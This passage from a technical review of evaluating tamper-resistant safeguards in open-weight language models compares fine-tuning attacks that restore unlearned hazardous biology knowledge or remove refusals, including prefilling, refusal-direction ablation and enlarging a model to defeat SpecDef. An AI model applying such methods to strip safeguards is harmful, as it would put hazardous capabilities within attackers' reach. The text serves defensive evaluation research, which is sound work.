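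The choice of training data mattered too. Fine-tuning RepNoise on 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions, with less than half the compute of the attack that used 10,000 harmful examples. TAR recovered much of its accuracy on hazardous questions after training only on the text its developers had meant it to retain. An ensemble of attacks that train only on harmful data would miss both results.

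An early release of TAR needed no training at all. On the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, it scored close to guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers extract the answers from the full replies, and accuracy rose above 45%. Comparing letter probabilities avoids the problem of unreadable answers, but it can hide knowledge that the model would reveal in ordinary text. It is safer to try both methods and keep the higher hazard score. (TAR's developers fixed this weakness in a second release, but that model often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions.)

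### Thousands of steps claimed, hundreds verified

Casper and colleagues describe a gap between claimed resistance and the several hundred steps that outside tests find. Different units can explain some of that gap, but not for RepNoise or TAR. RepNoise's 10,000 examples, in batches of four, amount to 2,500 steps. Qi and colleagues report that TAR's developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, though Tamirisa and colleagues claim "hundreds of steps" in the abstract of their published paper. Rosati and colleagues needed 66 steps to pass 60% accuracy on a TAR version of a closely related model.

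Several hundred steps is also the best result, not the typical one. Casper and colleagues write that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone leading methods within dozens of steps, and that methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Che and colleagues attacked eight unlearning methods with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Every method that had preserved the model's general ability lost more than 30 percentage points of its protection on WMDP's biology questions. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

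Outside testers have a clear advantage over a defence's developers because they tune the attack after the defence is fixed, as a real attacker does. Developers often tune the defence against their own attacks and stop when it holds. Published outside tests may make defences look somewhat weaker than they are, since people who fail to break a defence are less likely to publish.

### A separate attack for each budget

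If all the points on a cost-to-recover curve come from one long run, as in the experiments by Zloczower and colleagues, the curve also understates what a short attack can do, because the run has a long warmup.

Suppose the learning rate climbs linearly to its peak over the first 100 steps. By step 50, the total learning rate applied is equivalent to 12.5 steps at the peak. An attacker who plans to stop at step 50 could instead reach the peak after five steps and hold it there, for a total equivalent to 47.5 steps at the peak. That is nearly four times as much, a rough measure of how much further the weights could have moved.

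The best attack settings also depend on the defence. A fast start suits a short attack on most models, but it could trigger the instability that protects TAR. An attacker with only 50 steps has to balance speed against stability, and an evaluator can only find the best balance by searching at that budget. The best learning rate also varies by defence in the results of Rosati and colleagues. At the highest of their five rates, TAR and another unlearning method, NPO-SAM, look about equally resistant, with 66 and 63 steps to recovery. But NPO-SAM takes only 43 steps at a lower rate, while TAR takes at least 66 at every rate they tested.

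An accurate curve therefore needs a new search at every budget. The table estimates the work for one model, using eight fine-tuning attacks and the 40 trials per attack that Hossain and colleagues ran. The estimate also includes five repeats of each attack's best settings with different seeds, and assumes that every run uses its whole budget.

| | One budget (1,024 steps) | Five budgets (64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 steps) |
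|---|---|---|
| Search runs | 320 | 1,600 |
| Repeats with new seeds | 40 | 200 |
| Tampered models to score | 360 | 1,800 |
| Training steps | 368,640 | 714,240 |

The five-point curve takes less than twice as much training as the single score but five times as much scoring. For six defences and their parent, the evaluator would have to score 12,600 models instead of 2,520.

An evaluator can produce the curve with less compute. Every checkpoint from every run counts as an attack at its own step count, so the evaluator can pool them all and plot the highest hazard found at each budget. The search at each smaller budget could also start from the best settings at the next larger one. If that cut the search to 10 trials per attack at the four smaller budgets, the curve would need 640 search runs, twice as many as the single score. Nobody seems to have tested whether 10 trials are enough, and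 TAR's sensitivity to the schedule gives reason to doubt it.

### What one set of attacks predicts about another

No ensemble can include every attack, so it matters how much the attacks in it reveal about the ones left out. Che and colleagues studied this by running 11 attacks on each of 65 models, all made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by unlearning hazardous biology. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the weights or activations.

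In a principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combinations of them, three combinations explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked. This suggests that a few well-chosen attacks would reveal most of what all 11 do.

However, most of the overlap is among the weaker attacks. Pruning, which deletes some weights, and harmless fine-tuning had much the same pattern of success as simple prompt attacks. Harmful fine-tuning, both full and LoRA, had a different pattern from all the other attacks, and results varied a good deal between fine-tuning attacks. The analysis also weighted each model by how well unlearning had removed the hazard while preserving ability. The best TAR model scored 0.09 on that measure and the best method scored 0.96, so TAR, the defence that resisted fine-tuning most, had almost no influence on the result.

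Che and colleagues then tested how well tampering predicts the success of attacks that the evaluator has not seen. The better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also ran a prompt attack whose details most of the team did not know. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

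This is good evidence that a developer who tests with fine-tuning will rarely underestimate prompt attacks, but it is not evidence about new tampering attacks, because all the unseen attacks worked through the prompt. The results for RepNoise and TAR are more relevant to tampering, and they show that the result of one fine-tuning attack can be a poor predictor of the result of another that differs only in its seed or schedule.

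TAR also shows that an ensemble of attacks can be adequate for most defences and fail on one. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks by Che and colleagues raised a TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 points, and the best of their tampering attacks reached 36%. Qi and colleagues reached more than 60% with 1,000 steps. The weights may not have been identical, but the difference in attack length, 16 steps against 1,000, probably explains most of the gap.

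Adding attacks to an ensemble doesn't necessarily widen its coverage. Of the 28 attacks that Qi and colleagues counted in TAR's original biology tests, 20 used the same fine-tuning method on the same dataset, with different settings. Evaluators would probably learn more by varying the data, the schedule and the training method together than by adding prompt attacks. Casper and colleagues list kinds of tampering that researchers have not yet tried adversarially against tamper-resistant models, including merging a model with another and training a second model on its outputs.

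### Attacks that need no training

Attackers do not have to fine-tune a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested two other attacks on three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its initial training; and a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructing defence. One attack combined a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) with prefilling, in which the user writes the opening words of the model's reply. The other removed the component of the model's activations linked to refusal.

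Safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning remained brittle, and the rate of harmful responses rose substantially. This is unsurprising for a self-destructing defence, because these attackers never do the training that would trigger it.

The first attack changes neither weights nor activations, so it falls outside the definition of tampering used here. But an attacker will take whichever route costs least. If $C_{\text{train}}(h)$ is the cost of reaching hazard $h$ by fine-tuning and $C_{\text{free}}(h)$ is the cost without training, the attacker pays

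$$C(h) = \min\{\,C_{\text{train}}(h),\; C_{\text{free}}(h)\,\}.$$

The second term is close to zero on an axis that counts training steps. If prompts alone bring a model to a hazard of 0.6, a curve that starts at 0.05 and reaches 0.6 after 300 steps counts 300 steps too many. Evaluators can correct this by running the training-free attacks first and starting the curve at the highest hazard those attacks reach. The worst-case score needs no such correction if the ensemble includes these attacks, because it already takes the maximum over all attacks.

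The problem is more serious for refusal than for knowledge removal. On the RMU model that Che and colleagues attacked, the best prompt attack raised hazardous biology accuracy from 26% to 34%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 57%. A prompt can get a model to answer, but it does much less to restore knowledge the model can't easily access. For unlearned models, the training axis still measures most of the attacker's effort.

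### A limit on slowing training down

An ensemble of ordinary attacks can also fail completely against a defence that an informed attacker could break. Rosati and colleagues built such a defence, SpecDef, which reshapes a model's weights so that normal training becomes unstable but the model's outputs stay almost the same (MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.6 points). They applied SpecDef to an unlearned Llama model and trained it at five learning rates. When the defence was strong enough, training broke down in every run within about ten steps, and accuracy on hazardous questions stayed near or below chance. Three specialised optimisers also failed at high defence strengths.

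SpecDef would score close to perfect on both measures, with a worst-case score near its floor and a censored cost. But SpecDef works by slowing training down, and Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who understands it can restore the normal speed by enlarging the model. They confirmed this on a small scale by defending one layer of a Llama model, which regained hazardous knowledge within a few steps once it was enlarged enough.

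The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing convergence, the process by which training settles on a solution. For these defences, it gives an upper bound on the true cost to recover that no experiment with standard attacks would have found. An evaluator should at least ask what an attacker who had read the defence's code would do, and running the same attack with more settings does not answer that.

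### Which score suffers more from weak attacks

Weak attacks distort the two scores differently. Suppose the true worst-case hazard is 0.1 after 10 steps, 0.3 after 100 and 0.8 after 1,000, and then stays flat. An evaluator whose best attack needs ten times as many steps for the same result would measure 0.1 after 100 steps, 0.3 after 1,000 and 0.8 after 10,000. More generally, if the attack is $f$ times less efficient, then

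$$C(h) = f\, C^*(h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W(b) = W^*(b/f).$$

The measured cost of reaching 0.8 is ten times too high, whatever budget the evaluator allows. The worst-case score is 0.3 instead of 0.8 at 1,000 steps, but exactly right at 10,000. A large budget therefore makes up for an inefficient attack in the worst-case score but not in the measured cost. The error in the worst-case score is also limited, because hazard cannot exceed 1, whereas a cost can be wrong by any factor.

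Variation between random seeds is another source of error in the cost-to-recover estimate. For one unlearning method, GradDiff, Rosati and colleagues report an average of 223 steps to recovery at one learning rate, with a standard deviation of 248 over three runs. These figures are consistent with two runs that succeeded after about 80 steps and one that had not succeeded when it stopped at 510. An attacker who restarted with a new seed whenever a run had not succeeded after 80 steps would spend about 120 steps on average, roughly half the reported average. A worst-case score at 510 steps would count the attack as successful if any one of the three runs succeeded.

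Supporters of curves can reasonably reply that a curve still climbing at its last point shows the budget was too small, while a single score of 0.3 doesn't. That warning is valuable, but evaluators can get it from the doubling check with much less work than a full curve takes. Comparing the defended model with its parent might also cancel the error, if the attack were equally inefficient against both. TAR is a counterexample, because the original schedule was a poor attack on TAR in particular but worked well enough on ordinary models.

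When the evaluator has limited compute, the worst-case score at a large attack budget is the safer choice, because the evaluator can search for attacks at that budget alone and any remaining inefficiency in them matters less. This advantage shrinks at budgets small enough to separate defences that all eventually fail, because the hazard curve is steep there. Neither score accounts for kinds of attack left out of the evaluation, such as prefilling or the enlargement that defeats SpecDef.

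Evaluators can make narrower claims so that a stronger attack is less likely to prove them wrong. Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A tamper-resistance score reported with similar details, including the attacks, the settings searched and the number of seeds, remains true after someone finds a better attack, though a developer can then learn less from it about what real attackers can do.

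## Recovering a removed capability versus teaching it from scratch

Stronger attacks usually train the model on more hazardous material, and any model that trains on enough of it will learn the subject. Suppose a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions climbs from 25% to 60% during an attack. The defence may only have blocked access to knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have erased the knowledge and the model then relearned it from the attacker's documents. The cost-to-recover curve and the worst-case score can look the same in both cases.

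The difference determines how much data an attack needs. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a small sample of documents can bring back facts that the sample doesn't contain. If the knowledge is gone, the attacker has to find a source for every fact, and someone who already has all those sources has less use for the model.

### Choosing reference curves

Evaluators can tell recovery from teaching by running the same attack on other models. The undefended parent shows how the attack affects a model whose knowledge is intact. A filtered reference model, trained from the start without the hazardous data, shows how long the attack takes to teach the subject to a model that never learned it. The ceiling is the cost of training a comparable model from scratch on unfiltered data. For a recovery threshold $h$, the costs should normally fall in this order:

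$$C_{\text{parent}}(h) \le C_{\text{defended}}(h) \le C_{\text{filtered}}(h) \le C_{\text{scratch}}(h).$$

The filtered model should need less training to learn the subject than a new model, because it has already learned language and general science. If a defended model needs only slightly more training than its parent, most of the knowledge is still easy to recover. If it needs about as much as the filtered model, the defence works about as well as never teaching the subject. If it needs more, missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the filtered model lacks that knowledge too. The defence must be making the model harder to train, as SpecDef does, and the evaluator should then check whether it also slows harmless training.

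The threshold should be no higher than the parent's score before the attack. Rosati and colleagues set theirs 12 points above the starting score of their undefended Llama model. That model had never undergone unlearning, so the points it gained came from the attack either teaching it something or drawing out knowledge that the test had missed. The step counts for the defended models probably partly reflect the same effect.

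### Models that never saw the material

Few evaluators have a filtered reference model, because making one takes a complete training run. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full data and the others on data without documents related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the biology behind WMDP, and checks reduced these to a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any training document with two or more of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of the main training set. The weak version used the classifier only in the last phase of training, where it removed about 5% of documents, compared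 with 9% for the strong version. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

On WMDP's biology questions the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the strongly filtered one 39.9% and the weakly filtered one 41.2%. Guessing gives 25%, but the filtered models' higher scores don't necessarily mean they kept hazardous knowledge. Three other language models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. On the other 868 questions the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones about 34%. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. General ability fell only slightly, with the weakly filtered model scoring 44.7% on MMLU and the unfiltered one 45.7%.

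These scores suggest that 25% is the wrong target for unlearning. A model that was never trained on the hazardous documents can still rule out bad options and apply ordinary biology. An unlearned model that scores 26% on the same questions has probably either lost the use of those skills or learned to answer badly on anything that resembles the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for two passes over the 24,453 documents, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. For comparison, they attacked the unfiltered model after defending it with circuit breaking, alone or combined with LAT. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal representations of hazardous text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier post-training defences.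 Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Wikipedia text contains very little about the hazard, so the knowledge that came back after circuit breaking must have been in the weights all along.

The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. Training each model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, roughly 460 times as much. The experiment therefore gives only a lower bound on the cost of recovering the capability in the filtered models, and that bound is a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, but they think data may become the bottleneck. Building WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000, and those documents are a fairly harmless proxy. Hazardous documents may be much harder to collect, though nobody has measured how much harder.

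Rosati and colleagues needed 126 steps to bring a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model to 60%, which is hard to reconcile with the 10,000 steps of resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported. But the unfiltered model scored below 60%, so much of the gain was probably teaching, or practice at the test. The two attacks must have differed a great deal, most likely in how closely the training data resembled the questions, because O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific documents. An evaluator comparing filtering with unlearning has to use the same data for both. Under Rosati and colleagues' attack, filtering still outperformed TAR, but only by a factor of about two.

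Someone who has built a new defence for Llama can't obtain a filtered Llama to compare it with, but they can apply the defence to O'Brien and colleagues' public unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered versions. These models are weaker than others of their size, so a defence that does well on them might not do as well on a more capable model.

### How close other methods come to filtering

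In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why a hazard score measured before an attack is weak evidence of removal. They trained a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half in English and half in Korean, with Korean standing in for the hazard. They trained a second model on the English half alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model picked it up much faster, because copying had changed its behaviour but left its Korean in the weights. A newly initialised model that had copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one.

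This suggests a defence. A developer can unlearn a capability and then train a fresh model to imitate the result, so that the visible behaviour carries over and the hidden knowledge doesn't. A cheaper variant, UNDO, adds noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the damage by imitation. More noise means more repair work and more resistance. Lee and colleagues score the resistance on a scale between ordinary unlearning and filtering:

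$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearn only}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearn only}}},$$

where $P$ is performance in the relearning test. A score of 0 means no better than unlearning alone and 1 means as good as filtering. On the language task and a similar one in arithmetic, the strongest setting matched filtering with 60–80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

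Anyone can interpret the scale, but the result depends on when the evaluator measures $P$. With enough training every model learns Korean, so the differences in the formula shrink and the ratio becomes unstable. The result also didn't carry over fully to a larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training corpus contained.

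Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* how many training tokens a model needs to relearn a removed capability. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves some of a model's neurons and attention heads for the hazardous subject during training. Documents labelled as hazardous can update only the reserved part, which the developer sets to zero at the end. The model also stores there most of what it learns from hazardous documents that the labelling missed, whereas a filter would let those documents update the whole model. SGTM needs about 6% more compute to reach the same general knowledge.

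The experiment used models with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Each model was then fine-tuned on biology text until its prediction error matched that of a model trained on the full dataset.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
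| SGTM | 92 million |

Recovering the capability from the RMU model took 13 million tokens, about 14% of what it takes to teach the same material to a model that never saw it. Without the filtered models for comparison, an evaluator might think 13 million tokens was a lot. The table also shows how much the result of a worst-case test depends on its token budget. At 34 million tokens, the most a TamperBench attack can use, only RMU would have failed. At 100 million, all four would have failed, although three of them had no biology to recover and were learning it for the first time.

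*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) builds on this approach with an 800-million-weight model that has separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. If deleting a module leaves a model that relearns the subject as slowly as a filtered one, a single training run could supply reference models for several subjects. That would first need checking against real filtered models.

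*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports larger numbers from removing individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. For its largest models, token filtering gave an effective compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times, against about 30 times for document filtering. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts text on the removed subject only as well as an unfiltered model pretrained with one 7,000th of the compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

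The slowdown measures how weak the model is in the filtered subject at release, not how much training an attacker would need to teach it that subject. A large model with broad general knowledge may learn a new subject from far less text than a small model would need, so teaching it could take a modest amount of training even when the slowdown is enormous. Only a fine-tuning attack on the token-filtered models can show whether this is true.

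### Testing on facts that the attack left out

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a test that takes less compute because it needs no filtered model. The evaluator divides the hazardous facts into two groups that reveal as little as possible about each other and unlearns both. The evaluator then fine-tunes the model on one group and measures its accuracy on the other. Since the fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, any the model recovers must have been in the weights. According to Xiao and colleagues, Deeb and Roger found that such attacks could recover more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge.

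Xiao and colleagues ran a version of this test when they attacked their own unlearned models. One of their sets of facts pairs twentieth-century events with their dates, which suits the test because knowing the date of one event barely helps in guessing the date of another. The table compares RMU with the combination of methods that did best on the biology questions. The last column shows the accuracy gained during the attack as a share of the accuracy lost to unlearning.

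| Facts | Method | Original model | After unlearning | After the attack | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (WMDP) | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Biology (WMDP) | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |
| Dates of events | RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |
| Dates of events | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 12% |

RMU had hidden most of the knowledge it seemed to remove. The combined method either erased the knowledge or hid it well enough that this attack didn't recover it, and the test doesn't show which. A longer attack or another kind of training data might still recover it.

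A small gain doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge returned, because fine-tuning on questions also gives practice at answering them. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after filtering out any with hazardous biology. Accuracy on the harder WMDP questions rose by about 2 points in both the filtered and the unfiltered model. If a filtered model is available, an evaluator can subtract this effect. With $V_D$ as the defended model's accuracy on the facts left out of the attack and $V_F$ as the filtered model's,

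$$\text{recovered} = \left(V_D^{\text{after}} - V_D^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(V_F^{\text{after}} - V_F^{\text{before}}\right).$$

The 3.6 points that the combined method lost on biology could be little more than practice. RMU's 23 points could not.

The harder problem is finding independent facts. Unlike dates, biological facts are often related, so a model trained on a paper about one virus also learns something about its relatives. Part of the gain on the held-out questions may therefore be legitimate inference from the training half, which would make an unlearning method look worse than it is. Comparison with a filtered model would again show the size of the error.

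The test also doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. A defence could pass it perfectly and still leave a model that learns the whole subject from a few hundred documents. The test shows whether the attacker has to supply those documents, and the cost-to-recover curve shows how many are needed.

### What an attack's own data adds

The strongest evidence of recovery comes from attacks that train the model on data with no hazardous information. Researchers call the return of removed knowledge after such training benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger could undo the unlearning of business questions by fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

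The earlier BLUR benchmark reported that training on data closer in topic to the removed material brings back more of it. Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so one pass over a larger dataset meant more training steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best result at any step, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, training on placeholder text in mock Latin brought back about as much as training on passages about Harry Potter.

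The evaluators then looked for a better explanation, using 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They took a version of Llama 2 trained on these answers, had it unlearn ten of the authors, and checked whether further training would make it give their full names again. Training on other questions about the same ten authors worked poorly, even though their names appear in that text. Training on questions that asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test, worked much better. In one setting, the first kind of data restored none of the names after many steps, while the second restored them after a few. The second kind didn't contain the ten names, so they must have come from the model's weights.

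This finding complicates any attempt to classify attacks by how much their data teach. Text on the subject can bring back little, and text with nothing to teach can bring back a lot if it has the right form. An attack ensemble should therefore include harmless data written in the style of the hazardous test. (The invented authors are an artificial case, since the model learned about them in a short round of fine-tuning. Knowledge from years of scientific text may not be so sensitive to wording.)

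Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of data more directly in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They sort unlearning by whether the loss is reversible and whether it also damages knowledge that the model should keep. In one experiment, several unlearning methods cut a 6-billion-weight model's accuracy on a set of scientific abstracts and computer code from 78.9% to well below 70%. For two of those methods, one pass of fine-tuning on the same material brought accuracy back to about 77%.

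That result doesn't separate recovery from teaching, because the attack trained on the text that the test covered. But Xu and colleagues also relearned from retained text of a similar kind and from unrelated text, in amounts matched to the removed set. All three worked, and the removed text worked fastest. An evaluator can use this comparison to put an upper limit on teaching. Any gain from unrelated text is recovery or practice with the test. The extra gain from the hazardous text mixes recovery with teaching, so teaching accounts for at most that amount.

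Developers want the fourth category of unlearning, an irreversible loss without wider damage. Xu and colleagues found it exceptionally hard to achieve and identified only one case that seemed to qualify. They also found models that had lost everything and could not relearn it, and these would score highly if relearning were the only test.

### Refusal needs little data

An attack on a refusal safeguard needs to teach the model almost nothing. Ten examples like those that jailbroke GPT-3.5 don't contain the answers to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, so a tampered model's good answers must come from what it already knew. A refusal test is therefore an independent-facts test by default, provided the test prompts don't appear in the attack's data. Qi and colleagues found that most of RepNoise's test prompts did appear there.

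The filtered reference model is also much less useful here. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion weights, built by other researchers, one of which had been trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training documents, while a general tendency, such as a willingness to help or to be rude, doesn't depend on particular documents in the same way. The models were small, and this explanation is still a hypothesis.

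For refusal, the relevant reference is the undefended parent. A developer could still estimate a ceiling from the cost of training a compliant model, but the figure would have little practical meaning because other people's compliant models are freely available.

### Whether one ranking can cover both

The same experiments give a reason to doubt that a single ranking can cover both refusal and knowledge removal. Filtering far outlasted circuit breaking when the hazard was biological knowledge, but it did little against compliance with harmful requests, where circuit breaking was effective. A combined ranking could place either method first, depending on how many questions of each kind the score included.

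O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave each model the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one, because filtering does not stop a model from using text in its prompt. An attacker who already has the relevant papers can therefore get around filtering by putting them in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, although such an attacker could also read them without help. Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the text. No defence, alone or in combination, held up when a model was fine-tuned and then given the text with the questions.

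Plotting both kinds of defence on the same cost-to-recover axis wouldn't help much. The refusal defences would fall at a few dozen or a few hundred examples, and the filtered models at hundreds of millions of tokens. That gap would mainly reflect the difference between changing a model's behaviour and teaching it new knowledge, which wouldn't help a developer who worries about phishing.

Ranking models by hazard makes more sense than ranking them by type of defence. For everyday crime, where nearly every model has the knowledge, the test is whether the model complies, and a filtered model with no refusal training should come last. For biological weapons, the test should require the model both to answer and to give correct expert content, and neither StrongREJECT nor WMDP measures both. Refusal and knowledge-removal defences could then be compared fairly, because an attacker would have to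 overcome whichever safeguards the model had.

A model with both safeguards would cost an attacker roughly between the larger of the two costs and their sum:

$$\max(C_{\text{refusal}}, C_{\text{knowledge}}) \;\lesssim\; C \;\lesssim\; C_{\text{refusal}} + C_{\text{knowledge}}.$$

Removing refusal takes a few dozen examples and supplying the missing knowledge takes thousands of documents, so the two limits are almost equal and refusal training adds very little to the work of tampering. Refusal training still stops people who only type prompts. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to prompts filled with examples and to attacks on its activations, but improved its resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all.

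## Turning a curve into a ranking, and when the two methods disagree

To rank defences on even a single hazard, evaluators have to reduce each cost-to-recover curve to one number. They can use the hazard at a chosen budget, the cost at a chosen recovery threshold, the average hazard over a range of budgets, or the cost as a multiple of the same attack's cost on the undefended parent. Each number leaves out most of the curve, so two defences can swap places when an evaluator switches to a different number or changes its settings.

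### Two invented defences

In this invented example, evaluators run the same attack ensemble on an undefended parent and on two defended versions of it. Defence A delays the attack but eventually fails completely. Defence B fails early, but its hazard score levels off below the parent's.

| Hazard score after | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
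| Parent | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Defence A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Defence B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The next table summarizes these curves. The costs are calculated by assuming that hazard rises in a straight line between the measured points when steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width.

| Summary | Parent | Defence A | Defence B | Ahead |
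|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at 100 steps | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.60 | A |
| Hazard at 1,000 steps | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.65 | B |
| Steps to reach 0.5 | 6.6 | 290 | 32 | A |
| Steps to reach 0.75 | 40 | 700 | more than 10,000 | B |
| Multiple of parent's cost at 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 4.8 | A |
| Multiple of parent's cost at 0.75 | 1 | 18 | more than 250 | B |
| Mean hazard, logarithmic axis | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.51 | A |
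| Mean hazard, linear axis | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.67 | B |

Each kind of summary ranks A first with one setting and B first with the other. The two curves cross at about 460 steps, where both defences have a hazard of 0.63. With a limit of 500 steps, which Tamirisa and colleagues give as an example of a reasonable limit, B would be ahead by 0.02, while with 400 steps A would be ahead by 0.04.

### Where the curves cross

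The worst-case score and the cost to recover rank A and B differently only if the evaluator picks a budget on one side of the point where the curves cross and a threshold on the other. A ranks first at a budget of 100 steps or a threshold of 0.5, and B ranks first at a budget of 1,000 steps or a threshold of 0.75. With a budget of 100 steps and a threshold of 0.75, A ranks first by worst-case score and B ranks first by cost to recover. An evaluator who chose 100 steps was probably thinking of attackers with few resources, and one who chose 0.75 was probably thinking of severe hazards.

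If the curves never cross, the choice doesn't matter. Suppose A's hazard is no higher than B's at any budget. Then any budget that is enough to reach a hazard of $h$ on A is also enough on B, so

$$W_A(b) \le W_B(b) \ \text{for all } b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C_A(h) \ge C_B(h) \ \text{for all } h.$$

A's mean hazard is also no higher than B's on any axis, so every summary gives the same order, apart from ties. An evaluator can't rule out a crossing by measuring only one budget, but in this example a very small budget and a very large one would have been enough to show it.

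Ehghaghi and colleagues found a real crossing with prompt attacks. For each number of queries $\lambda$ that the attacker may spend on a harmful request, they recorded the share of requests that succeeded, $R(\lambda)$, and the average compute spent per request, $\bar C(\lambda)$. Their compute at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$C_{@\tau} = \min_\lambda \{\, \bar C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge \tau \,\},$$

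which they set to infinity if the attack never reaches $\tau$. They compared Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version that had extra safety training, at a threshold of 50%.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B (trillion operations) | SafeRL (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, which uses the weights to search for a prompt | never reached | 189 |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt | 31 | 45 |
| JailBroken, which uses ready-made templates | 21 | 25 |

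With PAIR, the original model was more robust at low compute and SafeRL at high compute. With GCG, SafeRL was less robust at every level. Neither result affects the compute needed to reach 50%, because JailBroken needs the least against both models, and slightly more against SafeRL. Evaluators should therefore look for crossings between the models' $W(b)$ curves, which record the best attack at each budget, rather than between curves for single attacks.

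The formula for $C_{@\tau}$ carries over to tampering with two changes. First, it no longer needs to average compute over requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues had to do this because a prompt attacker spends compute separately on every request and stops when one succeeds. A tampering attacker trains once and gets weights that answer every request, so the compute for that training run is enough. Second, a test with a finite budget can't establish that the required compute is infinite, so a censored value such as "more than 10,000 steps" is more accurate than infinity.

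An average over prompts can also hide a reversal in some harm categories. With the template attack, breaking SafeRL took about five times as much compute in some categories as in others. SafeRL's extra training increased the compute needed most for harassment and misinformation, but it made cybercrime content easier to elicit per unit of compute than on the original model. A developer worried about cybercrime could reasonably reverse the overall ranking.

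### Weak and strong attacks in TamperBench

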